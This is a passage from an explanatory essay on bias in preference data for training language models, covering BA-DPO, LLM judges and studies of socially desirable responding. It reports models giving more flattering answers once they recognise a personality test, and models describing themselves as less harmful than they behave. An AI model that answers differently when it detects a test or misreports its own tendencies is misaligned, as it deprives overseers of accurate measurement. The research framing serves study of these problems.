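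The developer has to settle the shared part some other way. By default, BA-DPO leaves the attribute about as common as it was in the original model's responses. The developer can instead choose a target, such as having the attribute in half of all responses. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision because the labels don't determine it.

In the main experiment on BA-DPO, each response ended with a signature, and most of the 60 simulated raters favoured women's names. The original model signed with women's and men's names about equally often. In the smaller of two models, ordinary DPO raised the share of women's names to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. Returning to the original model's default behaviour removed the bias because an even split was the correct result.

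The correct result is less clear with real raters. Ferrara and colleagues also used 30,847 judgements by 227 people who tended to choose longer answers. Ordinary DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. But longer answers are sometimes better, so the right length is unknown. On deportation, the default could remove a sincere preference for balance as if it were a bias. The original model's share of balanced responses is not evidence of what raters privately want.

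Ferrara and colleagues suggest that judgements from raters known to be unbiased could determine the shared level, but a developer has no obvious way to identify such people on political topics. A list experiment could provide this level without identifying anyone, by putting the average bias on the deportation pair at about 0.33. In BA-DPO, an error of the full 0.33 would multiply the odds of a balanced response by e^(0.33/β), which is about 1.4 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 0.2. A smaller β here lets training move the assistant further from the original model, the reverse of the β used earlier.

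BA-DPO can also estimate one average bias for the whole pool, without identifying individual raters. In the signature experiment, this version produced almost the same model as the version that estimated each rater's bias separately. The separate estimates were accurate, correlating at 0.95 or higher with the biases the researchers had planted. On political prompts, such estimates would record each rater's leanings, which is what a cautious rater fears. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating them as personal data. For deportation and similar topics, a developer would do better to use the pooled version, which doesn't create individual estimates.

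## When the rater is a language model

Developers can also collect preference data by giving a language model the prompt, both responses and some instructions, and recording its choice as the label. This is much faster and cheaper than hiring people, and some preference data now comes from these model judges. A paid rater might conceal a view to protect their income or please a reviewer, but those reasons don't apply to a model judge.

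But developers usually train the judge partly on people's judgements, so it can inherit their biases. In the immigration example, 56% of raters said they preferred response A, but only 45% privately did. A judge that learned from those labels and always gave its most likely answer would choose A every time, so asking it 1,000 times would produce 1,000 labels for A, compared with 560 from the original raters.

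### Flattering answers to personality tests

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard 100-question personality test with answers on a five-point scale. The test measures four traits that people generally approve of (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness) and one that they generally disapprove of (neuroticism). The researchers varied the number of questions in each prompt and started a new session for every batch.

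GPT-4's scores became more flattering as the batches of questions grew, moving an average of 0.82 points toward the desirable end between batches of 1 and 20, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. All eight models compared at batches of 1 and 10 shifted in the same direction, by amounts ranging from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

The likely reason is that a larger batch is easier to recognise as a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of the questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as giving it five questions at once. Negating all the questions cut GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with statements may explain some of the shift, but probably not all of it.

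The answers to single questions aren't necessarily the honest ones. GPT-4's averages for them ranged from 2.87 to 3.64, close to the middle of the scale, where noncommittal answers would also fall. The experiment is good evidence that a model's answers depend on whether the questions look like a test, but not that the model has a less flattering underlying personality.

In an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, attributed the tendency to the training text and to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to answer personality tests this way. If he is right, the bias in language models used as raters comes partly from human raters.

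Newer models can shift their answers at least as easily, although the main evidence comes from a different kind of test. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families play 50 invented people with assigned personalities. Each model answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On rating scales, the second instruction made all nine models' answers more desirable on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. When the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant.

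Okada and colleagues told the models to fake their answers, so their results don't show how much models do so without being told to. The forced-choice result depended on matching the statements for desirability. One response to a political prompt may look much more acceptable than the other, so the result doesn't show that preference comparisons are safe from faking.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether such questionnaires are valid for models at all. Indirect prompts may give different results from direct questions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes research in which models avoided claiming less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them in other contexts.

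### Descriptions that mention a sensitive group

Hiding a sensitive feature among others, as conjoint experiments do, seems to work less well on models than on people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave the same descriptions of fictional people to human respondents and eleven models. In one task, respondents acted as landlords and used a five-point scale to rate how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing.

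German respondents rated trans applicants about 0.2 points lower than otherwise similar men who were not trans. Llama 70B gave trans applicants similarly low ratings before instruction tuning, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher than the men. On a separate benchmark of questions that lacked enough information to answer, instruction-tuned models still tended to favour stereotypical answers.

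Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approving responses that the models learned after their initial training, but they acknowledge that they did not train models to test this. The contrast between the two tasks suggests that a developer can't assume a conjoint design will reduce bias in a model judge. It doesn't prove a concealed prejudice, because the tasks differ in more than how openly they mention a group.

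### Three kinds of error in labelling tweets

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, examined labels instead of self-descriptions. Three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about seven billion parameters) labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte compared their labels with the human labels in an existing dataset and repeated each task with four versions of the instructions. These are the results with neutral instructions:

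| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged as hateful | Tweets labelled as against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 73% | 3% | 32% | 24% | 28% |
| Mistral | 31% | 17% | 5% | 60% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 53% | 44% |

Kotte identifies three patterns. Zephyr was lenient about offensive language, rarely using the "offensive" label even when it applied. Mistral and Qwen2.5 overcorrected on hate speech, flagging more than half of the harmless tweets. Human annotators labeled 67.5% of the abortion tweets as against abortion, but all three models classed many of the tweets as neutral.

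A total can hide these errors. Zephyr labelled 43% of tweets as hateful, the same share as in the human labels, because the hateful tweets it missed and the harmless ones it flagged cancelled out. Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's share of anti-abortion labels from 44% to 37%, while letting it reason before labelling raised the share to 54%.

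The audit provides better evidence of the errors than of their cause. If both too few and too many hate-speech labels count as social desirability bias, almost any error that leans in one direction fits the theory. Mistral scored about as badly on irony, where neither label is embarrassing, as on hate speech (0.624 and 0.622 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The abortion result comes from only 280 tweets, and a small model may label a tweet "none" because it fails to detect an implied position. Kotte cautions that larger models may behave differently.

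When the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Mistral labelled 75% of tweets as hateful, but a developer who knows how often it misses hateful tweets and how often it wrongly labels other tweets as hateful can calculate the correct figure, 43%. Measuring those rates requires human labels that the developer trusts, and people may not label sensitive pairs of responses honestly.

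### A list experiment on three models

If models give approved answers to direct questions, they might answer less direct ones differently. In *Hidden Topics*, Maxim Chupilkin tried a list experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The prompt described an academic survey and asked only how many of the listed statements the model agreed with.

The baseline list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, and the Earth is flat). Each longer list added one of four sensitive statements, which said that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike or discrimination "can sometimes be justified". A placebo list added the statement that the Sun rises in the West. Chupilkin ran each list 100 times on each model, shuffling the statements every time.

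Adding the placebo did not detectably change the counts. Chupilkin also asked about each statement directly, 100 times as a yes/no question and 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Statements that raised the count | Statements approved in yes/no answers | Statements averaging above 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | None | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |
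| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

Chupilkin concludes that the list uncovered approval that Sonnet and Gemini did not express when asked directly, while GPT-5's answers were largely consistent across formats.

### Do the counts reveal a hidden view?

For a model, a difference of 0.2 between the average counts would mean that it counted the sensitive statement in about 20 of every 100 runs, not that a fifth of some population approves of torture. More runs give a more precise average for one model and one prompt, but they don't measure how a different wording would change it.

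The list also doesn't hide the model's answer. The correct baseline count is always two, so a count of three on a longer list is as revealing as a "yes". Greater privacy therefore can't explain why the counts of Sonnet and Gemini rose. Another explanation available to Chupilkin is that safety training discourages explicit endorsements but has less effect on numerical answers.

The placebo shows that models don't just report a higher number for any longer list. But the placebo statement is plainly false, so it can't show how models count a debatable one. A better control would be harmless and debatable, such as "Arriving late to a party can sometimes be justified." If a model counted that statement in a list more often than it agreed with it when asked directly, the list format alone would be enough to produce a gap.

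Agreement with the sensitive statements is weak evidence of approval because their wording makes it easy to agree. "Can sometimes be justified" is true if there is a single acceptable case, however unlikely. Someone who opposes every existing surveillance programme could still agree that one might be justified during a deadly epidemic. Similarly, most people accept minimum driving ages, which are a form of discrimination. The baseline statements are all factual, which may also encourage a model to treat the sensitive one as a claim to check for exceptions.

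A real difference between formats can arise even when the model isn't concealing anything. Suppose a model leans 40% toward agreeing with a statement. It might answer 40 on the scale, say no every time to a yes/no question because no is the more likely answer, and count the statement in 40 of 100 lists. All three results would reflect the same mild leaning, and the list would appear to uncover hidden approval only because the yes/no question had rounded 40% down to zero.

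Chupilkin anticipates some of these objections. He writes that models have no beliefs or intentions in the human sense, that his results depend on the prompt and settings, and that the method finds tendencies that may affect a model's output in some contexts. He recommends always including a placebo and direct questions. He also argues that outsiders can run the method without access to a model's internal workings, that the results are easy to understand, and that a model can answer thousands of variations without fatigue. The method can therefore serve as a test of consistency, even if it doesn't uncover anything hidden. The debatable control and a range of wordings would be easy to add.

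A stronger test would check whether the counts predict the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran such a test in *Strangers to Themselves* on six smaller models, using lists of behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The correlation between the rates implied by the counts and how often the models behaved that way was 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.10). Randomized response gave a useful signal for only one model, and the researchers attributed that signal to how often the model took the evasive option.

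Direct questions did little better, with a correlation of 0.04 across a larger set of models and behaviours. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a flattering description of AI assistants in general. Their lists concerned behaviour, so the result doesn't refute Chupilkin's findings about moral statements. But it gives reason to doubt that indirect questions reveal accurate information that direct questions suppress.

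### Testing the labels themselves

A list experiment provides little information about the preference data a model would produce. A judge that counts "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified" among the statements it agrees with could still prefer either a balanced response about surveillance or one that argues against it. The reward model learns only from which response the judge chooses, so a developer should test those choices directly.

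Repeating a comparison under different conditions is easier with a model than with a person, because a new session removes any memory of the previous answer. The same judge can compare the same pair with the responses swapped, the instructions reworded, or a sentence added saying that reviewers will check its choice for political bias. If a judge picks the balanced response to a prompt about deportation in 90% of runs with that sentence and 70% without it, the sentence has shifted the labels by 20 percentage points. Repeating the test on many pairs would show whether the shift is general.

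The developer still wouldn't know whether 90%, 70% or some other figure matches what people privately prefer. Finding out requires human choices on the same pairs, collected in a way that encourages honesty. Using judges from several developers might cancel errors that differ between models, such as those on hate speech, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the models share. All three of Kotte's models, for example, understated opposition to abortion.
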